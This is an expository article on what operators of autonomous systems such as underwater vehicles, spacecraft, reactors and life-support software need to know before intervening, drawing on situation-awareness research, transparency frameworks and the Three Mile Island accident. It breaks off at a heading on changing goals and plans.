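# Situation awareness and operator intervention in autonomous systems

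## Operators, autonomous systems and situation awareness

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues given goals by choosing and carrying out its own actions for some time without instruction. Examples include survey submarines, driverless cars and software agents. Most have an operator, a person who is responsible for supervising the system and can change what it does. An intervention is a deliberate change the operator makes to the running system's behaviour, from moving a waypoint to cutting the power. Much of the research on what operators need to know before they intervene comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and a good deal of it concerns cockpits and industrial control rooms.

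For example, an operator on shore might be supervising a battery-powered underwater vehicle that has mapped one patch of seabed and is on its way to a second. Every two minutes the vehicle sends a short status message by sound, since radio hardly carries through seawater. In the last three messages, the distance to the next waypoint has not changed. The operator can wait, ask for more data, order the vehicle onward, or send an abort command that ends the mission and brings the vehicle to the surface for a boat to collect.

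The vehicle may have interrupted its transit to get a position fix, a rope may be holding it, its software may have failed to find a permitted route, or its position estimate may have frozen while the vehicle keeps moving. The first explanation is quite ordinary. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) describes an underwater vehicle that can surface partway through a transit, wait for a GPS fix and then continue, which looks like a fault to an operator who does not expect it.

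The stall that the operator sees as a stationary dot on the map can begin in any of several layers of the system, and the right remedy depends on which. The vehicle's goals are to map both patches and reach the recovery point by four o'clock. Its constraints are limits that any plan must respect, such as keeping a fifth of the battery in reserve and staying out of a shipping lane. Its plan is the ordered list of actions meant to reach the goals within those limits. Execution turns each action into commands to motors and fins, and sensing supplies the depth, speed, battery level and estimated position that the other layers depend on.

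Real systems are built similarly. In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues describe a robot arm for the kind of maintenance work astronauts might share with a machine. Its top tier produces a plan. The middle tier stores the known methods for each task and tries them until one works or none are left. The bottom tier runs dozens of small control routines, up to hundreds of times a second. A person can step in at any tier, from changing the plan to driving the joints directly.

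### Supervisory control

The operator in this scene is exercising supervisory control. The term comes from an analogy with managing people, in which a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates work out the details and report back in summaries. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) represents the arrangement as two kinds of computer. One deals with the human, and one or more others run the task. A delay or a narrow communication channel typically separates the two kinds. For the underwater vehicle, the delay is the two minutes between messages.

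Sheridan gave the human supervisor five main jobs: to plan, to teach (give the computer its commands), to monitor, to intervene and to learn. Before launch, the operator of the survey vehicle planned by choosing the patches and the battery reserve, then taught by loading the mission. The operator monitors by reading the status messages. If this stall turns out to be a position fix, the operator may learn to allow time for one in the next plan. The jobs feed into each other at different speeds. Monitoring leads to small adjustments almost at once, an intervention usually means giving new commands, and lessons reach the next plan only after the mission.

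Sheridan's short later essay *Automation* lists six jobs instead of five, adding diagnosing between monitoring and intervening. The operator ashore is now at that step, because monitoring has found something odd and nobody yet knows what it indicates.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is the usual name for what a diagnosing operator lacks. The most widely cited account is by the engineer Mica Endsley, who defined it in 1995 as perceiving the elements of the environment within a span of time and space, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. Each of these three levels builds on the one before.

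At the first level, perception, the operator notices that the distance has stopped falling, the depth has gone from thirty metres to four, and the active behaviour is "GPS". If the last two facts are on a second page of the display, many operators will miss them. At the second level, comprehension, the operator combines these facts and concludes that the vehicle is rising to get a GPS fix. Had the depth stayed at thirty metres with the motors at full power and no movement, the same stationary dot would have meant that something was holding the vehicle. At the third level, projection, the operator predicts that a vehicle getting a fix will resume within minutes and finish on time, whereas one straining against a rope will use some of its battery reserve and miss the recovery point.

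Designers still use these levels. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies them to a display for operators who may have to take over an autonomous vessel remotely. The display should help them understand what the system has detected, what the autonomy is doing, and when and where to take over manually.

Nobody can hold all of this in mind for every part of a complex system. Senaratne and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, define awareness in human-robot teams as the operator's conscious knowledge of the team's states, actions, plans and environment. What a person needs to know for the team to do well varies, so they reject the common assumption that it is best to know everything at all times. For example, the operator ashore does not need to know the fin angles until the vehicle starts to veer.

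Being sure is also different from being right, and Sheridan put numbers on both. Knowledge, in Sheridan's sense, is the drop in entropy (the spread of a person's belief over the possible states) as expectations narrow. If the four explanations of the stall are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. An operator who settles on one of them has 2 bits of knowledge, true or false. For the match between belief and truth Sheridan used the word calibration, and one of the measures offered for it is the relative entropy

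C = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the operator gives to state i and qᵢ is the reference probability, here the truth. A larger C means a worse match. Suppose the operator puts 70% on a position fix and 10% on each of the other explanations. That is only about 0.64 bits of knowledge. If the cause turns out to be a rope, C is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. For an operator who was *certain* of the position fix, C is infinite, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. The doubtful operator still has a way back to the truth.

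### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that better automation can make the operator's job harder. She was writing mainly about process plants, with examples from flight decks. In her account, designers see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

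Taking over control requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored for some time may perform like a novice. If the readings then look odd, the operator will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge held that people gain a working understanding of a process only by using it and seeing the results.

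Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time for this and must act on minimal information. Constant monitoring cannot solve the problem, because studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control.

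Suppose the underwater vehicle has completed forty missions without trouble. Its operator has had plenty of practice at reading status messages but has never had to free a snagged vehicle. If a rope is holding it today, the operator will be trying this for the first time on a real mission. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

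Bainbridge's paper builds its argument on other people's findings, some of which are mixed. In one study it cites, performance on a single control loop was better by hand, but in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator it was better with an autopilot. Automation can free a person to think. Bainbridge identified a narrower problem, which arises when the operator has nothing to do for long stretches and then must immediately do something difficult. Training helps only up to a point, since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes up this point, arguing that human factors engineering tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though the field's own remedies, such as procedures and automation,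 would seldom work without it.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who monitor automation instead of doing the task themselves. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, traces the loss of awareness to three sources: lapses of vigilance and misplaced trust, changes in the feedback that reaches the operator, and receiving information passively rather than handling it actively. The operator is then slow to detect that something is wrong, and slow to work out what the system is doing and take control.

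Endsley also states a general rule, the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Figures that Endsley takes from California's disengagement reports suggest how this happens. Google's self-driving cars, later Waymo's, covered 1,244 miles per disengagement in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017. Per mile, the person behind the wheel had less than a quarter as many occasions to practise taking over in 2017, but the cars were still far from safe enough to drive without that person. Endsley argues that the design of the interface and the division of labour can weaken this tendency. Experiments have since measured the loss of awareness and the effects of some remedies.

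### The present situation and the effect of acting

To intervene soundly, an operator needs an adequate picture of the current state of the system and its surroundings, and a model of what each available intervention would do compared with leaving the system alone. An operator can have one without the other.

Suppose a rope is holding the vehicle, and the operator has worked this out from the steady depth, the straining motors and the lack of movement. The operator has also correctly projected that the battery will fall below its reserve within the hour. This is good situation awareness at all three levels. The operator then sends the abort command, believing that it switches off the motors and lets the vehicle float up. On this model, though, the command makes the vehicle drive to the surface under full power. The propeller winds in the rope, and the outcome is worse than if the operator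 had done nothing.

Now suppose a different operator wrote the manual and knows exactly what abort does, how long the ascent takes and what it costs to send a boat. The vehicle has gone up for a position fix, but the operator has not looked at the second page of the display and thinks it is caught. The operator sends the abort command, which works as predicted but loses half a day's survey because of a stop that would have ended by itself in five minutes.

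The two kinds of knowledge overlap. Endsley's third level of situation awareness is already a prediction, and Endsley (2018) includes "when interventions are needed and what kind" in the awareness that operator and system should share. The term could be stretched to cover both kinds, but they involve different forecasts. The operator needs a forecast of what the vehicle will do if left alone as a baseline. Choosing between interventions takes a further forecast for each one, and those depend on different facts, such as how the abort routine works, what the planner does with a cancelled waypoint, and whether the vehicle can restart a half-finished survey. Keeping the two apart also helps accident investigators avoid the circular reasoning that critics of situation awareness have long complained about, in which investigators infer lost awareness from a bad response and then use it to explain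 that response. The operator who wound the rope into the propeller, for example, responded badly despite being aware of the situation.

The operator's situation awareness matters little in systems where one intervention is nearly always safe. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown for plants that can shut down simply and at low cost. An aircraft in flight cannot do this, and shutting down is a poor option for an undersea vehicle.

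The first kind of knowledge has had a standard name for decades, but the second has no settled name, though several fields have come close to one. Sheridan wrote that an operator who understands a process can run mental experiments to predict which control action is likely to work, while one who does not can only try things on the real process. In research on emergency response, *Operationalizing C2 Agility* separates the "situation space", which holds the facts of the case, from the "decision space", which holds the options and the information for comparing them. It calls a grasp of how good one option is relative to another "option awareness". In robotics, *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023) lets the operator of a marine robot ask how it would react if its internal state changed in a specific way. The second kind of knowledge can be described as a "model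 of intervention implications", meaning the operator's account of what would follow from each available intervention, compared with not intervening.

Option awareness is the nearest of these, but an autonomous system adds a difficulty that a flood or a fire does not. It keeps choosing its own actions after the operator has acted, using a record of the world that the intervention may have put out of date. Kortenkamp and colleagues encountered this problem with their robot arm. When a person took over part of a job and then handed back control, the robot had no way to determine how the person had left things. Resuming could be dangerous if the person had forgotten a fastener, and even a tool put down at a slightly different angle was enough to make the robot's model inaccurate. They therefore had the robot look for an object again before using it if some time had passed since the last look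 or an operation had just failed.

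## What the operator needs to know about the system and its surroundings

The robot arm had to check its tools again because its record of them might have been out of date. An operator who returns to a running system after a few minutes away has the same problem but more to check. Before choosing a command for the survey vehicle that has stopped getting closer to its waypoint, the operator needs to know the vehicle's surroundings and condition, what its software represents as true, its goals and constraints, its plan, what it did between messages, what it predicts will happen next, and how uncertain all of this is. Any of these can change which command is right.

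The effect of an intervention depends on the vehicle's actual surroundings, including things the vehicle may not detect. The abort command brings the vehicle to the surface, which is harmless in open water but dangerous under a fishing boat. A vehicle whose sonar points at the seabed will not detect the boat, so the operator has to learn about it from another source, such as a ship-tracking service.

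The vehicle's condition limits which commands it can carry out. If a thruster has failed, a new waypoint will not get the vehicle moving. If the battery is low, the operator may have only one attempt to free the vehicle before it has to surface.

The software's record of the world, often called its beliefs, can be wrong even when every part of the vehicle works. For example, if the position estimate froze half an hour ago while the vehicle kept moving, the planner still computes routes from the old position. Moving the waypoint would only produce a new route from the wrong starting point, so the operator should leave the plan alone and correct the estimate, perhaps by ordering a GPS fix. To notice the error, the operator has to compare the software's record with independent evidence.

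The operator needs to know the system's goals and constraints because they can explain a stop that looks like a fault. Suppose the vehicle stops because every route to the second patch crosses the shipping lane, which the mission file marks as forbidden. Ordering the vehicle onward would achieve nothing, and aborting would waste the mission. If the operator knows that the harbour has closed the lane to traffic for the day, they only need to lift the constraint, and the vehicle will find its own route.

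The plan shows what an intervention would displace. Deleting a troublesome waypoint might also delete a sonar calibration that the rest of the survey depends on.

Few operators watch continuously, so they also need a record of what they missed. In *And you did that why?*, Gersh, Cropper and colleagues looked at staff who run spacecraft that spend long periods out of contact. These staff must quickly work out what a spacecraft did between contacts and why, especially when it departed from the plan. The survey vehicle's record might show that it has already reversed twice to shake off a rope. A third attempt would then probably waste battery, and it may be time to send the boat.

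The operator can check the vehicle's behavior against its forecasts. If the software expects a position fix to take five minutes and eight have passed, a routine fix is a much less likely explanation for the stop.

Finally, the operator needs to know how accurate a position is, because a position accurate to ten metres is good enough for steering the vehicle through a fifty-metre gap between rocks, but one accurate to four hundred is not. How a display expresses uncertainty also matters. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, note that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 appears slight, but looks fivefold when written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest ranges or graphics in place of bare probabilities, though they admit that the research on this is far from clear.

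Showing an operator all of this information at once would be overwhelming. To choose what to show, Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, recommend Endsley's goal-directed task analysis. The analyst lists a person's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the facts each decision requires. Many of an operator's decisions are about interventions. To decide whether to abort, the operator needs to know the depth, the battery level and the traffic overhead. To decide whether to move a waypoint, they need to know the planner's constraints and the likely position error. People who supervise the same machine with different goals can therefore need different displays. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a planetary rover supervised by an engineer who monitors its health and a scientist who monitors its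 experiments.

### The SAT model

Chen and colleagues worked for the US Army, where soldiers increasingly share tasks with robots and planning software. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model turns Endsley's three levels of awareness into three kinds of information for a display. "Agent" here means the autonomous system.

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype control screen that draws a proposed route on a map as a dashed line, which becomes solid once the operator approves the route.

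Level 2 covers the agent's reasons, including the constraints it took into account. Suppose planning software picks a distant vehicle for a job when another is much closer. In one design from their review, an icon's size shows how soon a vehicle could arrive, and its opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. The closer vehicle has a large, faint icon and the distant one a smaller, solid icon, so the operator can see that the software chose the better-equipped vehicle. Another design shows fuel as a stack of blocks with a red line at the refuelling limit. If a new plan would take the vehicle below the line, the blocks there turn red.

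Level 3 covers expected results: the predicted future state, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty of those predictions.

The stated purpose is to help the operator make an informed decision about whether to intervene. Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate aspects of transparency, and they think an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. That seems right for simple approval. If the survey vehicle proposes to surface and gives a 95% chance of clear water, an operator with ten seconds to answer can approve without knowing the reasons. But an operator who wants to reject the plan and propose a better one will usually need them.

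A transparent display should lower operators' trust in an unreliable agent, so increasing trust is not the aim.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) presents a later version of the model in which information flows both ways, so the agent also receives the operator's goals, reasons and predictions. In one example, an agent reports that its plan respects three constraints. The operator knows from an intelligence report, which the agent lacks, that the third constraint no longer matters, and tells the agent to ignore it. Without level 2 information, the operator might never have noticed that the plan was worse than it had to be.

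The revision also describes how the three kinds of information change together. A new plan introduces new constraints, which change the predictions, and a failed prediction can make the agent plan again. So if a system replans often, an explanation that the operator read a minute ago may belong to a plan the system has since dropped.

### SAFE-AI and how it differs

Sanneman and Shah also base their framework on Endsley's work. The first level covers explanations of what a system did or is doing, the second covers why, and the third covers what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for a different result. The framework applies to planning systems and to programs that only classify things, such as the rover's software for recognising types of rock.

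They divide the third level into two kinds of prediction. In forward simulation, a person asks what would follow from a change, as when a user wants to add a constraint and see the new plan. In backward reasoning, the person asks what would bring about a desired result. An operator might ask the survey vehicle's planner what would happen if the battery reserve dropped from 20% to 15%, or what reserve would let it finish both patches by four o'clock.

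An explanation of a single decision does not answer "what if" questions. The operator may learn that the vehicle stopped because its route crossed the shipping lane, but still not know whether it would carry on if the lane were available, since the planner might then run into the battery limit. Sanneman and Shah separate "why" questions from "what if" questions because a reason for one action reveals only part of the system's model.

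In both frameworks, the goal is trust that matches the system's reliability, and constraints belong to the second level. Several other items are placed at different levels in the two frameworks.

| What the operator needs to know | SAT model | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings as they are | Outside the model | Outside the framework |
| The surroundings as the system perceives them | Level 1 | Level 1 |
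| The system's condition | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Goals | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Constraints | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Plan | Level 1 | Level 1 as a planner's output, level 3 while the system is carrying it out |
| Past actions | Levels 2 and 3, as past performance | Level 1 |
| Expected results and their uncertainty | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| What the system would do if something changed | Not in the three levels | Level 3 |

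Sanneman and Shah moved goals to the second level because a goal helps to explain an action. The change matters if a designer follows Chen and colleagues' advice and gives hurried operators only levels 1 and 3. Those operators would see the goal under the SAT scheme but not under the SAFE-AI scheme. Without it, they may think a vehicle that is efficiently pursuing the wrong goal is working properly.

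How a framework treats "what if" questions matters more for intervention. Chen and colleagues want interfaces that let operators compare several solutions in a "what if" mode, but they don't include this in the three levels. SAFE-AI includes it in the third level, which brings the framework closer to a model of the implications of intervening.

Sanneman and Shah also call the SAT model agent-centric, because it starts from attributes of the agent. They call their own framework human-centric, because it starts from what a particular person needs for a task, and they regard the two as complementary. A designer could use the SAT levels as a checklist and the task analysis to decide what to leave out.

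Neither framework can supply the information in the first row of the table. A system can display only what its sensors and files contain, so if the position estimate has frozen, even a fully transparent display will show the wrong position and sound reasoning based on it. Sanneman and Shah state that awareness of an AI system's behaviour is only one part of a person's situation awareness.

### Means, ends and a lost star tracker

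An operator tracing a fault needs to know how facts bear on one another, which sorting them into levels does not show. Gersh and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, represented these connections as a means-ends hierarchy. The mission's goals are at the top of the diagram, the spacecraft's components are at the bottom, and the functions that connect them are in between. Lines join each item to what it serves and what it depends on. An operator can follow the lines up from an item to see why it is there or why the spacecraft is doing it, and down to see how it is done.

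Their case was STEREO, a mission of two spacecraft that would photograph the sun from different positions and study coronal mass ejections, which are large eruptions of solar material. Complicated onboard rules would trigger automatic responses to problems. At each contact, controllers on the ground would have to find out which rules had fired and why.

In 2005, before the launch, Gersh and colleagues mocked up a display for one such contact. An orange line on the timeline across the top marks an automatic action. The rule fired because the star tracker, the instrument that follows known guide stars, had lost track. The trouble had begun at an earlier contact, when the controllers' scheduled update to the spacecraft's ephemeris, a data file that holds its position and motion, did not happen. Working from the old file, the spacecraft held the wrong attitude, or pointing direction, and the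 tracker lost its guide stars.

The controller discovers these events in reverse, starting with the tracker. The paper stops at the diagnosis, but a controller who looked no further than the tracker might be tempted to restart it or switch to a spare, if the spacecraft has one. Either would leave the spacecraft pointing the wrong way, because the tracker is not broken. Contact is intermittent, so the controller might not learn until the next session that the restart had failed, and might by then have written off a working tracker. The remedy is a fresh ephemeris, which lets the spacecraft correct its attitude and the tracker find its stars again. Someone should also find out why the update failed, or the same thing will happen again.

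The hierarchy gives the controller a path from the symptom to the cause. From the star tracker, the controller can follow the lines up to the function of measuring how the spacecraft is turning, and then to the function of keeping a stable attitude. Other lines lead back down to the guidance computer and the ephemeris it uses. Selecting the orange line enlarges and highlights these items. An ordinary hardware diagram might not have connected a data file such as the ephemeris to a physical component.

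The evidence for the design is thin. Gersh and colleagues showed paper mock-ups to one experienced mission controller, who was pleased with the highlighting, and later to other staff, who particularly liked the timeline. Gersh and colleagues did not measure whether the design helped anyone diagnose a fault faster. The method also relies on designers anticipating the routes by which a fault can travel, and it will not highlight a fault that takes a route they missed.

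### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back an emergency cooling system that had started automatically and that the reactor needed. The plant's safety equipment acted automatically and the operators could override it, though the plant was not fully autonomous. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed what the operators knew at each stage.

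In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure high enough to stop the water from boiling. Shortly after four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let off the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck and stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the cooling water escaped.

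A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had shut. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Nothing on the panel showed the valve's actual position.

Two minutes into the accident, with pressure falling sharply, the emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators took this to mean that the whole system had plenty of water. They had been trained never to let the system fill completely, or "go solid", because the pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, an operator shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

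The pressurizer level was misleading because it rose while the system was losing water through the relief valve. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the pressurizer. The operators even began to draw off more water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the fuel was severely damaged. The Commission found that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

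The operators were wrong about the system's state, so a reasonable rule led them to the worst available action. Cutting the flow might well have been sensible if the system had been closed and nearly full. The operator who knew about the rope made the opposite mistake, understanding the situation but misunderstanding the abort command.

Chen and colleagues classify such decisions by whether the automation is right and whether the operator overrides it. Overriding correct automation, as the crew did with the pumps, counts as disuse. Accepting incorrect automation is misuse, and the crew's reliance on the indicator light comes close to that. The scheme also includes a case in which the operator rightly overrides incorrect automation but then makes the wrong adjustment.

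There were other signs of the leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the operators were used to high readings there because of a small leak. An alarm at 4:11 indicated that water was collecting in the bottom of the containment building. After five o'clock the main cooling pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators switched them off because they feared the pumps would be damaged.

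The control room made it hard to put these signs together. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind events. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Some key indicators were on the back of the panel. Pressure and temperature were both displayed, but the operators had to work out for themselves that this combination meant boiling.

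At 6:22 the crew finally closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was, and one operator once testified that they had done it because they could think of nothing else to try. Closing the valve was the right intervention, but it did not give the crew a correct understanding of the situation, and they took almost another hour to turn the emergency pumps back up.

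Other investigations blamed operator error. The Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident but did not consider them the fundamental cause. It pointed to poor training, confusing procedures, the control room, and a warning that nobody had passed on. The warning followed an incident at another plant, Davis-Besse, in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open and operators also interfered with the emergency injection while the pressurizer level rose. That plant was running at only 9% power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged that operators everywhere receive clear instructions, but 13 months later none had been sent.

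### The dispute over situation awareness

Some human factors researchers think that saying the crew at Three Mile Island "lost situation awareness" explains nothing.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that their field is prone to folk models, which are everyday ideas presented as science. Their main example is complacency, the supposed tendency of people to relax when automation works well, and critics make the same charges against situation awareness. A folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. For example, "the crew lost situation awareness" is less informative than "the crew believed the relief valve was closed". Folk models are also immune to falsification. If every bad outcome counts as proof of lost awareness, no outcome could show the idea to be wrong. People also apply folk models to situations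 they were never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance.

In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) credits the researcher John Flach with an earlier warning about circular reasoning. An investigator attributes a pilot's loss of awareness to complacency, then cites the loss of awareness as evidence that the pilot was complacent. Dekker's concern is partly ethical, because investigators, courts and inquests now accuse practitioners of losing situation awareness as though it were an established cause.

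In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the earlier criticism. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can define and measure situation awareness separately from performance. They describe situation awareness as a continuing diagnosis of a changing world. Because the world is in a definite state at each moment, researchers can compare the diagnosis with the facts.

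Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique measures the operator's awareness directly. The researcher freezes a simulation at a random moment, asks the operator about the situation, and marks the answers against the simulator's record. For their rover, Sanneman and Shah would ask the engineer for the current battery level, then for the power needed to reach the next site, then whether the battery will last through the work there. Because the operator is scored before the outcome of the exercise is known, using the score to explain performance is not circular. It would count against the theory if people with high scores performed no better than people with low ones, but Endsley and others report that the scores do help to predict performance.

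The Three Mile Island accident supports the claim that awareness and performance are different. If the operator's testimony is right, the crew took their best action that morning, closing the backup valve, when they understood the plant's condition poorly.

The reply works better for experiments than for accident reports. Nobody could pause the accident at 4:05 to question the control room crew, so any later judgment that they had lost awareness is an inference from the outcome. Investigators can avoid most of this difficulty by naming the specific fact that someone had wrong and giving evidence of the mistake. The Commission did this with the relief valve, using the crew's testimony and the way the light worked.

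*Broken components versus broken systems*, a direct reply to Dekker's 2015 paper, argues that systems, not individuals, have and lose situation awareness. It concedes that Dekker's criticism would be correct if the concept really treated the operator as a broken part. *The ironies of human factors* makes the same criticism a decade later, and traces the picture of people as components to a mechanical analogy at least as old as Newton. Endsley rejects the idea that a system can have awareness, because a report or a display holds data but is not aware of anything.

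The wider view is useful to investigators because it helps them quickly look past the operator to the indicator light. Endsley's usage is more practical for deciding when to intervene, because the 285°F reading in the drain pipe could have saved the core only if someone in the control room had concluded from it that the valve was open.

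## The range of interventions, from shutdown to plan revision

The crew at Three Mile Island stopped the leak by closing a single valve, without understanding the accident. Most interventions require more understanding. An operator who reroutes the survey vehicle has to know why the software chose the current route, while pausing it for a minute in open water requires knowing little more than that it will not drift into anything.

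Operators can intervene in a running system in roughly eight ways, from ending its activity to permanently changing how it behaves.

| Intervention | What changes | What the system keeps doing | How normal operation resumes | What can go wrong | The least the operator must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The system abandons its task | Nothing, or a fixed safety routine | Someone restarts it, often after an inspection | The system needed power or motion to stay safe | That there is a danger, and that stopping is safe here |
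| Pause and resume | Some or all actions stop for a while | Sensing, monitoring and storing its plan | A timer runs out or the operator gives a command | The surroundings change, or nobody ends the pause | How long the system can safely wait |
| Manual takeover | The operator chooses the actions | Monitoring, and running any parts the operator has not taken | The operator hands back control | Commands conflict, or the software's records go out of date | How to do the task by hand, and the state of the system now |
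| Supplying a missing fact | The software's record of the world | Everything, with better information | Nothing has stopped | The fact is wrong | The fact itself, and what the software has on record |
| Changing a parameter or constraint | A setting or a limit | Pursuing the same goals | The operator restores the old value, or the change expires | The old value was protecting something | Why the old value was there |
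| Changing a goal | The result the system works towards | Planning and acting for itself | The system plans for the new goal and continues | The system drops half-finished work | What the system will give up |
| Revising the plan | The choice or order of actions | Pursuing the same goals within the same limits | The system continues from the revised plan | A later step depended on the one the operator removed | How the steps depend on each other |
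| Lasting reconfiguration | The system's behaviour in all future cases | Its ordinary work, once the change is in place | The new behaviour becomes normal | A cure for one case harms others | Whether the problem recurs, and who relies on the old behaviour |

Interventions lower in the table do not always require the operator to know more. Driving a fast machine by hand can require far more knowledge than correcting one fact in its records. A single control can also combine interventions from several rows. For example, the survey vehicle's abort command ends the mission but leaves the software driving until the vehicle surfaces.

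### Interventions in a life-support system

In 1997, four people lived for 91 days in a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Wheat in a separate chamber turned some of their carbon dioxide back into oxygen, and control software moved the two gases between the chambers, an airlock and storage tanks. The software had the same three tiers as Kortenkamp's robot arm. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) reports that earlier tests had needed two eight-hour shifts a day at the console. With the new software, engineers typically spent six to eight hours a week at it, plus extra hours whenever the crew burned waste or the wheat needed planting or harvesting.

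They still had to step in from time to time. In a short paper of 1999, Schreckenghost, in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, lists four ways in which people intervene in this kind of system:

- They volunteer new information.
- They take manual control when something goes wrong, either to run diagnostic steps or to override the automation.
- They carry out their own part of a task that they share with the system.
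- They alter the control software when equipment degrades or requirements change.

The interface supported these with two basic operations: changing the contents of the middle tier's memory and running one of the tier's tasks by hand. During the test, people intervened because of novel operations, uncontrollable events or an unavailable instrument, for safety, or because an engineer preferred a different tactic. Schreckenghost names seven design features that made manual intervention possible, and different features support different rows of the table.

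Safety interlocks, which block actions while a dangerous condition lasts, could suspend all control. This suspension is the closest the design comes to a shutdown, and it cannot last long in a sealed habitat because the crew keeps using oxygen.

Engineers seldom needed to stop everything, because they could pause a single procedure or keep the software from commanding an entire subsystem. For example, they could prevent it from injecting carbon dioxide into the plant chamber while people were inside. The monitoring software ran separately from the software that gave commands, so it continued to issue warnings during manual control and recorded the changes people made. The robot arm had no such record when a person handed back a half-finished job. The monitoring depends on sensors, though, so a loose fitting that no sensor measures would still go unrecorded.

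Engineers could switch between automatic and manual control while the software was running, and could activate each hardware controller individually. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues report in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* that an engineer could turn off the automatic transfer of oxygen, reroute the gas manually to try a new tactic, and then return to automatic control. The manual commands went through the same software, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active. Otherwise, the software might have closed a valve a second after an engineer opened it.

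A takeover can also be partial. Dorais and colleagues imagine a crew member on Mars steering a rover's camera while the rover continues its journey. When someone drives the whole rover, they want its software to prevent accidents such as tipping over or draining the batteries. In another example, a crew member replaces a wick in a water evaporator by hand, and the control software warns the person if the evaporator is still on. Safeguards like these reduce what the operator has to remember. They also mean that a system under "manual" control may not carry out every command, and operators should learn this before an emergency.

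Other people also need to know about a takeover. In a later year-long test of water recovery, Schreckenghost and colleagues found that engineers commonly told each other about manual actions by phone and email. An engineer who missed the message could easily mistake a valve that a colleague had closed for a fault and reopen it.

Supplying a fact disturbs the system least. When no sensor in the pipework could take a certain measurement, the software asked the engineers for laboratory results and then continued, using what they entered. The person who typed in the number did not need to know how the controller would use it. But a mistyped number is hard to detect, because the system keeps working normally with the wrong value. The operator of the survey vehicle faces the same risk when entering a position by hand.

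Three of the seven features let people change settings. Engineers could specify preferences, such as which instrument to use. They could take a sensor out of the control loop to calibrate or repair it, and the software adapted. They could also change warning thresholds and setpoints, the values that a controller tries to maintain, all without taking the software offline. The planner could change setpoints too, as it did for the airlock when the crew burned waste. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar value therefore has to work out whether a colleague or the planner set it, and why. A higher warning threshold will delay justified alarms, but raising it is especially tempting when an alarm keeps sounding for no good reason.

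### Changing the goal and changing the plan
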